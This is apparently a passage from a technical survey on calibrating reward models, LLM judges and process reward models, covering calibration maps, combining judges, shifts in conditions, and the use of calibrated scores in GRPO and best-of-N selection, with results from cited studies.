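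But the scores also vary a lot for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. In the newer dataset HelpSteer2, people's average ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Thresholds also transferred badly between datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect a real difference in quality, because the answers in the two datasets come from different sources, but a developer can't tell how much from the scores alone.

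### Training for an absolute scale

The most direct way to give reward-model scores a zero point is to train on ratings of individual answers. For each prompt, the squared error between scores and ratings has two parts. One depends on how the scores and ratings differ from answer to answer, and the other on the gap between the average score and the average rating. Adding a constant to every score changes only the second part, so that part ties the scores to the rating scale.

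Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the effect of that second part alone. They trained small models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with each prompt's correct average rating, with the averages shuffled between prompts, or with no average, using five random seeds for each version. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, using the correct averages raised the rating of the selected answers by 0.12 points compared with using none. Accuracy within prompts, the usual benchmark measure, fell from 76.1% to 75.3%, so a developer choosing by it would have picked the version that selects worse answers across prompts.

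Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, obtained absolute labels from real conversations instead of paid annotators. They used a language model to classify users' follow-up messages, and so labeled 186,000 answers with one of four levels: explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) or explicit satisfaction (4). Their reward model estimates the probabilities that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and is trained with the log loss on each. The score is one plus the sum of the three probabilities, which equals the expected level. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7.

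The middle probability, 0.6, is the predicted chance of a positive reaction, so evaluators can check it against what users did. But it applies only to users who react clearly. About 82% of follow-up messages in a sample contained no explicit feedback, and Peng and colleagues left out most such cases. An owner who wants to estimate the share of all users who are satisfied would need a different target prior.

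In Peng and colleagues' test on pairs, WildReward had an ECE of 2.8%, against 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Before calculating either model's ECE, they fitted a map from score differences to probabilities on half of the test set, so the result shows only that the differences can be converted into probabilities. Their second test used 948 individual answers from different conversations, and WildReward was clearly better than pair-trained models at separating answers with positive feedback from those with negative feedback. This test measures discrimination, and although its conversations were held out from training, they came from the same collection as WildReward's training data and were labelled the same way. On HelpSteer, where WildReward had no such advantage, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the answers it selected averaged 3.24, within the range of the other six models.

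Ordinal reward models can also learn from pairs. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) outputs a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and its win probability is the chance that a rating drawn for one answer exceeds a rating drawn for the other. The spread of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty, and two peaks can represent disagreement among annotators. A fixed scale alone does not make the ratings absolute, because training on pairs pushes preferred answers toward the top and rejected ones toward the bottom, including good answers that lost to excellent ones.

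The paper therefore labels some answers as good, normal or bad and trains the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. Its analysis of the score distributions suggests that the model captures absolute quality as well as relative rankings. The labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one percentage point. Those benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt, so their results cannot show that "good" means the same thing on every prompt.

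### Scores for unfinished solutions

Process reward models usually give each step of a solution a number between 0 and 1. Many researchers read this number as the probability that the solution will reach a correct answer. That event is well defined, so absolute calibration is easier to test for these models than for an ordinary reward model.

An evaluator estimates the true probability that a partial solution will reach the right answer by stopping the solution after some step and having a language model complete it many times from there. If 4 of 16 completions reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.25. Developers also create training labels this way. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticizes standard training for treating this noisy fraction as the true probability. With 16 completions and a true probability of 0.5, the fraction has a standard error of 0.125. Such noise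 can cause overfitting, but it does not explain a consistent bias, because the expected log loss against the fraction is still lowest when the model predicts the true probability.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open model of its size, with completion rates for six language models on MATH-500 and the harder AIME competition. They found a consistent bias. The table shows accuracy for a single attempt.

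| Model solving the problems | Accuracy, MATH-500 | ECE, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AIME | ECE, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 |

Scores that were too high accounted for nearly all of the squared error on AIME and for 71% to 92% of it on MATH-500. Park and colleagues write that the overestimation is worse for weaker models, which is true on MATH-500. On AIME, however, the two least accurate models have the smallest errors and the most accurate model has the largest. The AIME scores must have averaged roughly 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and roughly 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. The process reward model rated the weaker model's work lower, and because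 neither model solved many problems, the lower scores were closer to the truth.

The scores may be too high partly because they measure whether a step is correct rather than how likely the model is to solve the problem. The first line of a solution can be correct even if a weak model will finish the problem only 3% of the time. A score of 0.95 is then reasonable for the correctness of the step but far too high for the chance of success. Labels made from completions can cause the opposite error if they are read as measures of correctness. *SCAN* (2025) explains that they measure how often the completing model succeeds, so a correct step gets a low label if that model is weak.

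Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the success probability of the model that completed the solutions for the training labels, and q₂ is that of the model now solving the problem. If the first model is strong and would succeed from some step 80% of the time (q₁ = 0.8), and the second is weak and would succeed 30% of the time (q₂ = 0.3), a perfectly trained process reward model gives that step 0.8. This overstates the weak model's chances by 0.5. No single score can be right for both models, so a process reward model's calibration depends on which model it is scoring.

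Qiao and colleagues tested the two parts on mathematics problems with images. When the success rates came from the labelling model, the errors centered on zero for familiar kinds of problems. When a 2-billion-parameter model completed the solutions, the scores were too high on average, even for familiar problems, and more so for unfamiliar ones.

Park and colleagues corrected the bias by retraining the final layer of the process reward model to predict *quantiles* of the success rate. The 10% quantile, for example, is a cautious estimate that the true rate should exceed nine times in ten. With the median as the prediction, ECE on AIME fell to between 0.004 and 0.098. The lowest value, for Llama-3.2-1B, is not very informative because that model almost never succeeds, so always predicting zero would do about as well. On MATH-500, ECE fell substantially for the Llama models but only from 0.098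 to 0.086 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Two later methods refine this approach. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses conditional optimal transport, which guarantees that a higher quantile never gets a lower value. This method calibrated better than quantile regression when the process reward model already ranked solutions reliably. Qiao and colleagues train several reward models, give more weight to those that best predict held-out success rates, and then shift the weight toward the lower scores. The last step suits a solver weaker than the labelling model, but it would worsen the error for a stronger solver, whose chances the original scores would tend to understate.

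## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

Many of the faults described so far are in the scale of the scores. Judges tend to state too much confidence, process reward models overrate weak solvers, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A developer with some labelled cases can correct such faults by fitting a *calibration map*, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities or log-likelihood ratios. This doesn't require retraining the grader.

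### Three calibration maps

*Temperature scaling* has one adjustable number, T. If z is the log-odds that the grader gives to a target, the corrected probability is

P(target) = σ(z / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. A value above 1 pulls every probability toward 50%. For the earlier two-score grader with s = 8, this T is about 3.6. Temperature scaling cannot correct a bias toward one answer, because a log-odds of zero stays at zero.

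*Platt scaling* adds an offset:

P(target) = σ(a × s + b)

This is logistic regression with the score s as its only input, so s can be any number, including a raw reward. The offset b corrects a tendency to favor one answer, such as the one Ferrer and Ramos found in GPT-2.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. With yᵢ equal to 1 for targets and 0 for non-targets, it finds the function f that minimizes

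Σ (yᵢ − f(sᵢ))², subject to f(sᵢ) ≤ f(sⱼ) whenever sᵢ ≤ sⱼ

PAV, the pooling algorithm from the earlier example with eight answers, solves this problem. It produces a step function, which can fit any distortion that preserves the order of the scores.

| Map | Fitted numbers | Corrects | Does not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | scores that are all too extreme or all too cautious | a lean toward one answer |
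| Platt | 2 | the same, plus a lean toward one answer | distortions that vary along the scale |
| Isotonic | one per step | any distortion that preserves order | a wrong order |

None of these maps can improve a ranking. A strictly increasing map f keeps every pair of items in the same order, since f(s₁) > f(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂. The AUROC, the minimum Cllr and the winner of a best-of-N selection therefore stay the same. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing when T is positive, and Platt scaling is when a is positive. Isotonic regression gives every score on a step the same probability, so it can create ties and lose information.

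### How many labels a map needs

The number of labels needed to fit a calibration map depends on the grader. If the scale a is already known, the standard error of the offset b is about 1/√(Σ p(1 − p)), where p is each labelled case's probability of being a target. With an average p(1 − p) of 0.15, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.26, and an error of that size changes the odds by a factor of about 1.3. With 25 labels, the factor is about 1.7.

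An isotonic map must estimate each step separately, so ten steps need roughly 1,000 labels for the same precision. Steps near 0 or 1 need more. A step where only 1% of cases are targets needs about 1,500 labels, because nearly all of them are non-targets and provide little information about the exact rate. A developer with a few hundred labels is therefore usually better off with Platt scaling, unless the distortion is severe.

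### Replacing the prior

A map fitted in the ordinary way has the calibration set's prior built into it. To get a log-likelihood ratio ℓ, we subtract the log-odds of that prior, and to get a probability for another setting, we add the log-odds of the new one:

ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(π_old / (1 − π_old))

new probability = σ(ℓ + ln(π_new / (1 − π_new)))

Suppose that 40% of the answers in a verifier's calibration set are correct, and the map gives a new answer a probability of 0.90. The log-odds are 2.20 and the prior log-odds are −0.41, so ℓ is 2.60. This means the score is 13.5 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. On a harder problem set where only 5% of answers are correct, the prior log-odds are −2.94. Adding ℓ gives −0.34, or a probability of 0.42. On an easy set where 80% are correct, the same score gives a probability of 0.98.

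Speaker-recognition researchers usually skip the subtraction. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* fits ℓ = a × s + b by setting the probability to σ(ℓ + τ), where τ is the log-odds of a chosen prior, and weighting the two classes to match that prior. The fitted ℓ is already a log-likelihood ratio.

Replacing the prior is valid only if nothing but the mix of targets and non-targets has changed. As a model improves in training, its remaining wrong answers may become more plausible and receive higher scores. The old likelihood ratios would then be too favorable, and detecting the error would require new labels.

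### Fitting for one range of costs

If the true relationship between score and log-likelihood ratio is curved, a straight line can fit it well only over part of the range. The developer can choose which part by changing the prior in the fitting objective or the scoring rule.

*Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* tests both choices on one recognizer from the 2012 NIST evaluation. The fits used about 120 million scores from 2,019 speakers, and the test had about 80 million trials. The measure was the average cost at that year's two thresholds, 4.6 and 6.9. The Brier score and an asymmetric rule both gave lower costs than the log loss, and over a wider range of priors. The asymmetric rule penalizes a stated probability q by 2(1 − q) for a target and by −2 ln(1 − q) − 2q for a non-target. A fourth rule, which gives much more weight to extreme thresholds, did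 very badly because a few outlying scores dominated the fit.

The Brier score succeeds at such high thresholds because of the prior in the objective, even though it gives almost no weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. With a prior of 0.001, a log-likelihood ratio of 6.9 corresponds to a probability of one half, where the Brier score concentrates its weight. The log loss spreads its weight more widely, and its peak moves only about half as far, to around 3.5. The paper warns that the Brier score's advantage may not hold for small calibration sets, other recognizers or other thresholds, and that weighting a narrow range makes overfitting more likely.

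A nonlinear map doesn't require choosing a prior to fit for, but it needs more data. In *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition*, Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen (2014) used about 42 million scores from male speakers, of which roughly 29,000 were from targets. Each linear fit did well near the prior chosen for it and worse at others. Isotonic regression, which is nonlinear, did very well at almost every prior. It failed only where targets are rarest, which Brümmer and colleagues attribute to a shortage of false alarms in the fitting data.

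They also fitted a bell curve to the target scores and another to the non-target scores, then took the log of the ratio between them. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, this gives

ℓ = ½ ln(v₂ / v₁) + (s − μ₂)² / (2v₂) − (s − μ₁)² / (2v₁)

If the variances are equal, the squared terms in s cancel and the map is a straight line. Otherwise it is a parabola, which reverses direction at some score. Cacioli found that models' right answers had more variable scores than their wrong ones. In that case the parabola opens upward, and a low enough score would count as evidence that an answer is right. A developer who uses this map should check that no actual scores fall beyond the turning point.

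The best of the bell-curve methods had extra parameters for skewness and heavy tails. Brümmer and colleagues hesitated to recommend it before trying it on other data.

Graders rarely have nearly this much data. A safety filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about one false alarm on 1,000 labelled benign messages. Neither a special scoring rule nor a flexible map can learn much from one case. A straight line at least extends the trend from more common scores, but its result at a threshold of 4.6 is an extrapolation, and the developer should treat it as one.

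### Combining several graders

Logistic regression can also combine, or *fuse*, several graders:

ℓ = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + b

If the graders' errors are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and another 60%, whichever answer is correct. Their verdicts have log-likelihood ratios of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the first prefers A and the second prefers B, the sum is 0.98 in favor of A, which gives A a probability of 73% if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A judge that is right 30% of the time has a log-likelihood ratio of −0.85, so its reversed verdict is as useful as the verdict of a judge that is right 70% of the time.

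Real judges share many of their errors. Adding the log-odds from two identical copies of the 80% judge gives 2.77, or 94% confidence, although the second copy provides no new evidence. Fitting one logistic regression to both copies avoids this double counting by dividing a total weight of 1.39 between them, but calculating each judge's weight separately does not.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how serious the problem is. On about 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is roughly

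effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For the nine judges this gives 2.18. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such shared failure. If nine independent judges were each right two thirds of the time, they would all be right 512 times as often as they would all be wrong. The actual ratio was less than 6 to 1.

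*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports that 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36 provided 2.6 effective votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.36, or 2.8, effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. By the same formula, two judges provide 1.31 effective votes if they come from the same family and 1.49 if they come from different families. The panel still did better than any single member, so a few different judges are worth having, but extra prompts for the same model add little.

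### Whether to keep weak judges

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping inaccurate judges and calibrating the whole panel. The theoretical part of the argument is sound, because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless verdict, so more verdicts never raise its expected loss. Under the Brier score, for example, that loss is the average variance left in the label once the verdicts are known, and extra information cannot increase it. But a real predictor, unlike the ideal one, has to use labels to estimate the true probability for each combination of verdicts.

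Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges and reward models on four benchmarks, each with 350 to 2,985 pairs of answers. Each of 100 random splits used half of the pairs for fitting and half for testing. Li weighted each judge by its measured accuracy and then applied *beta calibration*, which replaces a probability p with σ(a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c) and can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts. The full panel had a lower log loss than the five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. The largest gap was on RewardBench 2, where the loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the five judges.

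On JudgeBench, a majority vote was right on 70.4% of pairs, and applying beta calibration to the share of votes raised this to 100%. The increase is probably an artifact of the labels. The vote share alone cannot identify which majorities are wrong, but a calibration map based on it can reach 100% if nearly every pair has the same correct label, because it then learns to give that answer every time.

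The isotonic regression results also suggest this. The isotonic map gave all pairs the same probability, yet its log loss was 0.001, the lowest value that Li's cap on probabilities allowed. A constant can do this well only if the labels hardly vary. Li attributes the result to overfitting, but an overfitted map should do badly on held-out pairs.

Temperature scaling cannot learn to give one answer every time, so its results are more informative, and they favor selecting the most accurate judges. On JudgeBench, the full panel had a log loss of 0.545 after temperature scaling, while the three most accurate judges had 0.501 without calibration. On RewardBench, the figures were 0.229 and 0.200. Before calibration, the full panel's loss on JudgeBench was 1.22, much worse than the 0.69 from always answering 50%. We would expect such overconfidence from adding up correlated verdicts as if they were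 independent. Li's experiments therefore give no good reason to keep weak judges, although a weak judge with unusual errors could still be useful.

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) examines how many labels a panel needs. It compares two ways of combining verdicts, using seven judges, four benchmarks, between 20 and 800 labels for fitting, and 30 random splits. The simple methods average the verdicts or give each judge a weight. A *joint table* stores a separate probability for every combination of verdicts, so it can capture patterns such as one judge being reliable only when another disagrees. But seven judges with two possible verdicts each can produce 128 combinations, and the table uses the overall average for any combination missing from the fitting data.

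The simple methods had a lower squared error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of them. Most differences were small. On LLMBar with 300 labels, the errors were 0.186 for the simple methods and 0.203 for the table. On Arena100K with 400 labels, they were 0.232 and 0.233. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

On every benchmark, at the largest label budgets, choosing the number of judges on a validation set gave the tables a lower error than using all seven. On SummEval, the error fell from 0.059 to 0.045. Each added judge splits the labels among more combinations, leaving fewer labels for each, so extra judges can raise the error in practice even though in theory they cannot hurt.

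Tables can outperform other methods when the judges' verdicts matter only in combination. Zhu and colleagues constructed data in which the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts. With 16 labels for fitting, 77% of test items had combinations that were absent from the fitting data, and the table's error was 0.224. By 512 labels, the fitting data included every combination, and at the largest budget the table's error was 0.061. The real benchmarks showed little sign of such patterns.

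Choosing a method also uses labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of them to rank the judges, half to fit the maps and a quarter to choose between the results, so an owner with 400 labels has only 200 for fitting. They recommend starting with one strong judge, a simple average and one or two weighted combinations, and adding complexity only if it helps on the validation labels. They did not compare a full panel with its most accurate members using the simple methods, so the question Li raised remains open.

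### When conditions change

A map that suits one kind of case may be badly wrong for another. In speaker recognition, background noise, microphones and languages all change what a score means. Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues addressed this in *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition* with *trial-based calibration*, which fits a new map for every trial. The system searches a large collection of labelled recordings for ones made in similar conditions to the trial's two recordings. It then pairs them up, scores the pairs and fits a logistic regression to the scores.

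Such a fit may have few labels, so the method adds a penalty for moving away from a global map with scale a₀ and offset b₀:

penalty = λ × L₀ × [((a − a₀) / a₀)² + ((b − b₀) / b₀)²]

Here L₀ is the loss of the global map and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fitted map moves away from the global one only as far as the better fit to the selected trials outweighs the penalty. Even with the penalty, results were unreliable with ten target trials but stable with 20 or more. If the system finds fewer than 20, it does not calibrate the trial. Ferrer and colleagues preferred this to using the global map because a badly wrong likelihood ratio could seriously harm a defendant in a criminal case.

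Across seven test conditions, Cllr was on average 32% higher (worse) with a single global map than with a map fitted on data from exactly the right condition. With trial-based calibration, it was less than 2% higher. When the system could decline trials, it rejected 16% of them if the collection contained matching recordings and 82% if those recordings had been removed. Without the option to decline, trial-based calibration was no better on average than the global map when matching data was missing.

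The system sometimes failed to detect unfamiliar conditions. On clean interviews in Australian English, it accepted 87% of trials even though it had no matching data, and Cllr was more than double what a calibration map fitted to matching data would have given. Results were similar on Arabic studio recordings from a separate FBI collection. Although the recognizer separated speakers unusually well in both cases, its calibration was poor. Ferrer and colleagues suspect that their similarity measure was not trained enough on clean recordings.

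Ferrer and McLaren (2020), in *A Speaker Verification Backend for Improved Calibration Performance across Varying Conditions*, replaced the search with a model that calculates a and b directly from the two recordings. Its scores were better calibrated overall than those from trial-based calibration, and it processed one test set in under 10 seconds instead of about 3,000 minutes. It still failed on clean recordings of Chinese speech, unlike anything in its training data, and it had no way to withhold a score. Results also varied so much between training runs that Ferrer and McLaren had to use development data to choose the best of many runs.

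For a grader, the equivalent of recording conditions might be the subject, the length of the response or the model that wrote it. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such features to predict how reliable each of ten judges would be on a particular text. Its system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability. The resulting scores correlated better with human ratings than those of any single judge or fixed panel. But the test measured only ranking, and its texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. The system also returns a score for every text, however unfamiliar.

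Even changing a judge's prompt can invalidate its calibration map. When Zhu and colleagues altered the prompts of four judges on LLMBar, about a third of the individual verdicts changed. The judge's owner should therefore check calibration again after changing the prompt or when a provider updates the underlying model, although there is little direct evidence on how well maps work after model updates. Changing the model being graded can matter too, since the process reward models in the previous section were miscalibrated by different amounts for different solvers.

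Owners can refit the map as new labels arrive. Subasic and colleagues tested this on 1-to-5 ratings and found that *streaming quantile matching* ranked best overall. This method replaces each judge rating with the human rating at the same percentile. If 30% of the judge's ratings are 4 or lower and 30% of human ratings are 2 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 2. The method needs only running counts of each rating, so it can update after every label. The dataset affected the results more than anything else, including the judge.

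Quantile matching makes the overall spread of ratings match the human one, but does not make individual ratings trustworthy. Even a judge that rated at random would get the human share of each rating after matching. An owner who needs probabilities for decisions can instead refit a Platt map with the speaker researchers' penalty, using the old map as the default. The new labels should come from a random sample of all recent cases. If people label only the messages a filter has blocked, the owner will learn about its false alarms but not its misses.

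## Using grader scores to train and select models

An increasing calibration map leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can improve only decisions that depend on more than the order. Only some uses of a grader involve such decisions.

### What each method depends on

Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt, and a grader gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 of being correct. The table compares these scores with two altered versions. The first doubles every score and adds 1. The second triples the log-odds, which makes the grader overconfident.

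The table also shows each answer's *advantage*, which Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) calculates by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

| Scores of the four answers | Best of four | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
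|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | first | 0.35, 0.05, −0.05, −0.35 | 1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4 |
| 2.8, 2.2, 2.0, 1.4 (doubled, plus 1) | first | 0.70, 0.10, −0.10, −0.70 | 1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4 |
| 0.999, 0.77, 0.50, 0.015 (overconfident) | first | 0.43, 0.20, −0.07, −0.56 | 1.17, 0.55, −0.19, −1.52 |

Best-of-N selection picks the first answer every time. GRPO with division treats the first two rows identically, because shifting the scores or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages. The overconfidence in the third row does change them, because it distorts the scores nonlinearly. Without the division, doubling the scores doubles every advantage, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate.

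Dividing by the standard deviation also discards a calibrated grader's uncertainty. If the grader can hardly tell four answers apart and scores them 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, their advantages become 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The best and worst answers count as much as they would if the grader were confident. Without the division, the largest advantage would be 0.02.

Scale matters for every method once a developer adds another term to the score, such as a length penalty. Suppose the first answer loses 0.4 for being very long. With the original scores, it drops to 0.5, and the second answer wins with 0.6. With the doubled scores, it drops only to 2.4 and still beats the second answer's 2.2.

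Sums of several rewards have the same problem. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) trained models to use tools, using a reward that weighted the final answer at 0.7 and an LLM judge's scores for the intermediate work at 0.3. If such a judge gave only scores between 0.8 and 1, it could change the total by at most 0.06, far less than the weight of 0.3 suggests.

Many training runs also penalize the model for moving away from its starting version. The usual penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(reward/λ). With λ = 0.5, the probability of the answer scoring 0.9, relative to the one scoring 0.6, rises by a factor of 1.8. With the doubled scores it rises by a factor of 3.3, the same as if the developer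 had halved λ. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation breaks this relationship, because the result no longer depends on their original scale.

A cutoff for filtering training data depends on the scale too, as well as on the zero point that Bradley–Terry training leaves open.

### A good correlation and poor choices

Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so a grader can look accurate across a whole dataset and still choose badly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100.

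The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels for quality, which many developers would accept. But picking the highest-rated response gave only 21% of the improvement a perfect judge would have given over a random pick. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got poor responses from every model, and the judge's ratings and the labels were both low for those prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variance in the labels. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, which contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. A judge that could not compare responses to the same prompt could therefore still have reached 0.41.

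As the theory predicts, calibration did not help. In a comparison of five judges on 500 prompts, isotonic regression raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered the share of the possible improvement achieved by 0.3 percentage points. A map that also used response length raised that share by 2.6 points, mainly by breaking ties, but put more pairs in the wrong order. The choice of judge mattered far more. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 19%.

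Asking the judge to compare responses directly gave mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. But when the judge compared every pair among four candidates, direct comparison did worse than separate ratings and used at least twice as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini's share fell from 26% to 12% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 80% to 69% on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and the 40 prompts can't have been typical, because GPT-5's separate ratings achieved 80% on them but only 21% on the main 5,000.

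A judge's measured performance also depends on which responses are in the test set. Adding a deliberately bad response for each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar responses. A developer choosing among several samples from one model should therefore test the judge on such samples.

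### Training with a calibrated grader

Few experiments have used a calibrated grader to train a model. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) did so in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, with a method they call reinforcement learning from calibrated decision rewards (RLCDR). Their employer, FuturixAI, built the grader, FxAI-DM, from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

The grader reads a problem, a response and a question such as whether the final answer is correct. It returns a probability for each permitted reply, without writing any text and without seeing the reference answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They then applied a Platt map, which they had fitted on 1,024 labelled answers by four other models to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The map stayed fixed during training. (Their abstract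 mentions about a hundred labels, which was enough in separate tests without training.)

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems from a set of 5,584. They left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards for each problem, so that the calibrated probabilities kept their scale.

They repeated the training with three other rewards. The first came from the ordinary 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, using its token probabilities for the same question and its own Platt map. The second was the answer key. The third was a coin toss, an important control for Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards once raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, possibly because the model had already seen the benchmark.

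| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Grader's ECE during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% | |
| Coin toss | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% | |
| Token probabilities, same base model | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 0.141 |
| RLCDR | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% | |

On MATH500, RLCDR beat the coin toss by 4.0 points, far more than chance differences between test problems would explain. It was 0.1 points behind the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.75 points behind to 1.5 ahead. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, too few to tell the better rewards apart.

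Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the calibration errors on the 25,600 answers that the model wrote during each run, which they checked against the answer key. RLCDR's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the model had learned to exploit the grader. Answers grew from 837 to about 1,050 tokens, but they grew just as much in training with the answer key.

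RLCDR led the token-probability judge by 1.3 points (p = 0.16), which leaves open whether the better-calibrated grader trains a better model. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so better ranking could not help there. Another reason for the small lead may be that the token-probability judge's scores were on average 0.09 to 0.13 too low, and GRPO subtracts the part of such an error that a whole group shares.

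The experiment also can't isolate the effect of calibration. No run used FxAI-DM's uncalibrated scores, and FxAI-DM also had better discrimination than the token-probability judge (AUROC 0.956 against 0.943). Its Platt map was close to a pure shift in log-odds, much of which cancels within a group. The results better support the finding that a grader without reference answers can train a model about as well as the answer key on ordinary mathematics problems. However, that evidence comes from only one training run per reward and one small model, with a grader about 15 times its size.

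### Hard problems and programming

The untrained model solved at most three of eight attempts on 1,758 of the training problems. When all eight attempts fail, the answer key gives each of them zero and the model learns nothing. For these problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore added partial credit. They asked the grader which step contained the first error and calculated the expected share of steps before it, which they call progress. With r as the calibrated probability that the answer is correct, the reward was

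reward = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

The partial credit seems to be informative. When the model restarted failed solutions just before the step the grader had flagged, it solved 13.3% of them, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after that step. For randomly chosen steps, the figures were 9.1% before and 9.7% after.

After 50 steps of training on the hard problems alone, accuracy on MATH500 was 74.1% with this reward, 75.3% with the answer key, and 75.7% with the answer key plus partial credit for failed attempts. All three beat the original 72.2%, but the differences between them are within the noise.

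The grader was overconfident on these problems, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. Much of the gap probably comes from the prior, because 36% of answers were correct in the data used to fit the Platt map. Using Bayes' rule to adjust for the lower rate here subtracts about 1.0 from the log-odds, which turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.27.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the weaker result to overconfidence. They note that correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. But overconfidence explains only part of the 0.41. The wrong answers' average probability must have been below the overall average of 0.28, so at least 0.13 of their reward was partial credit, which the formula is designed to give.

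The map fitted on mathematics also worked poorly for programming. In a test without training, its scores for programming answers had an ECE of 0.142, and only 74% of the answers with an uncalibrated score above 0.9 were correct. Refitting the map on 100 labelled programming answers lowered the ECE to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it cannot foresee every hidden test the code will fail.

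### When errors only slow learning

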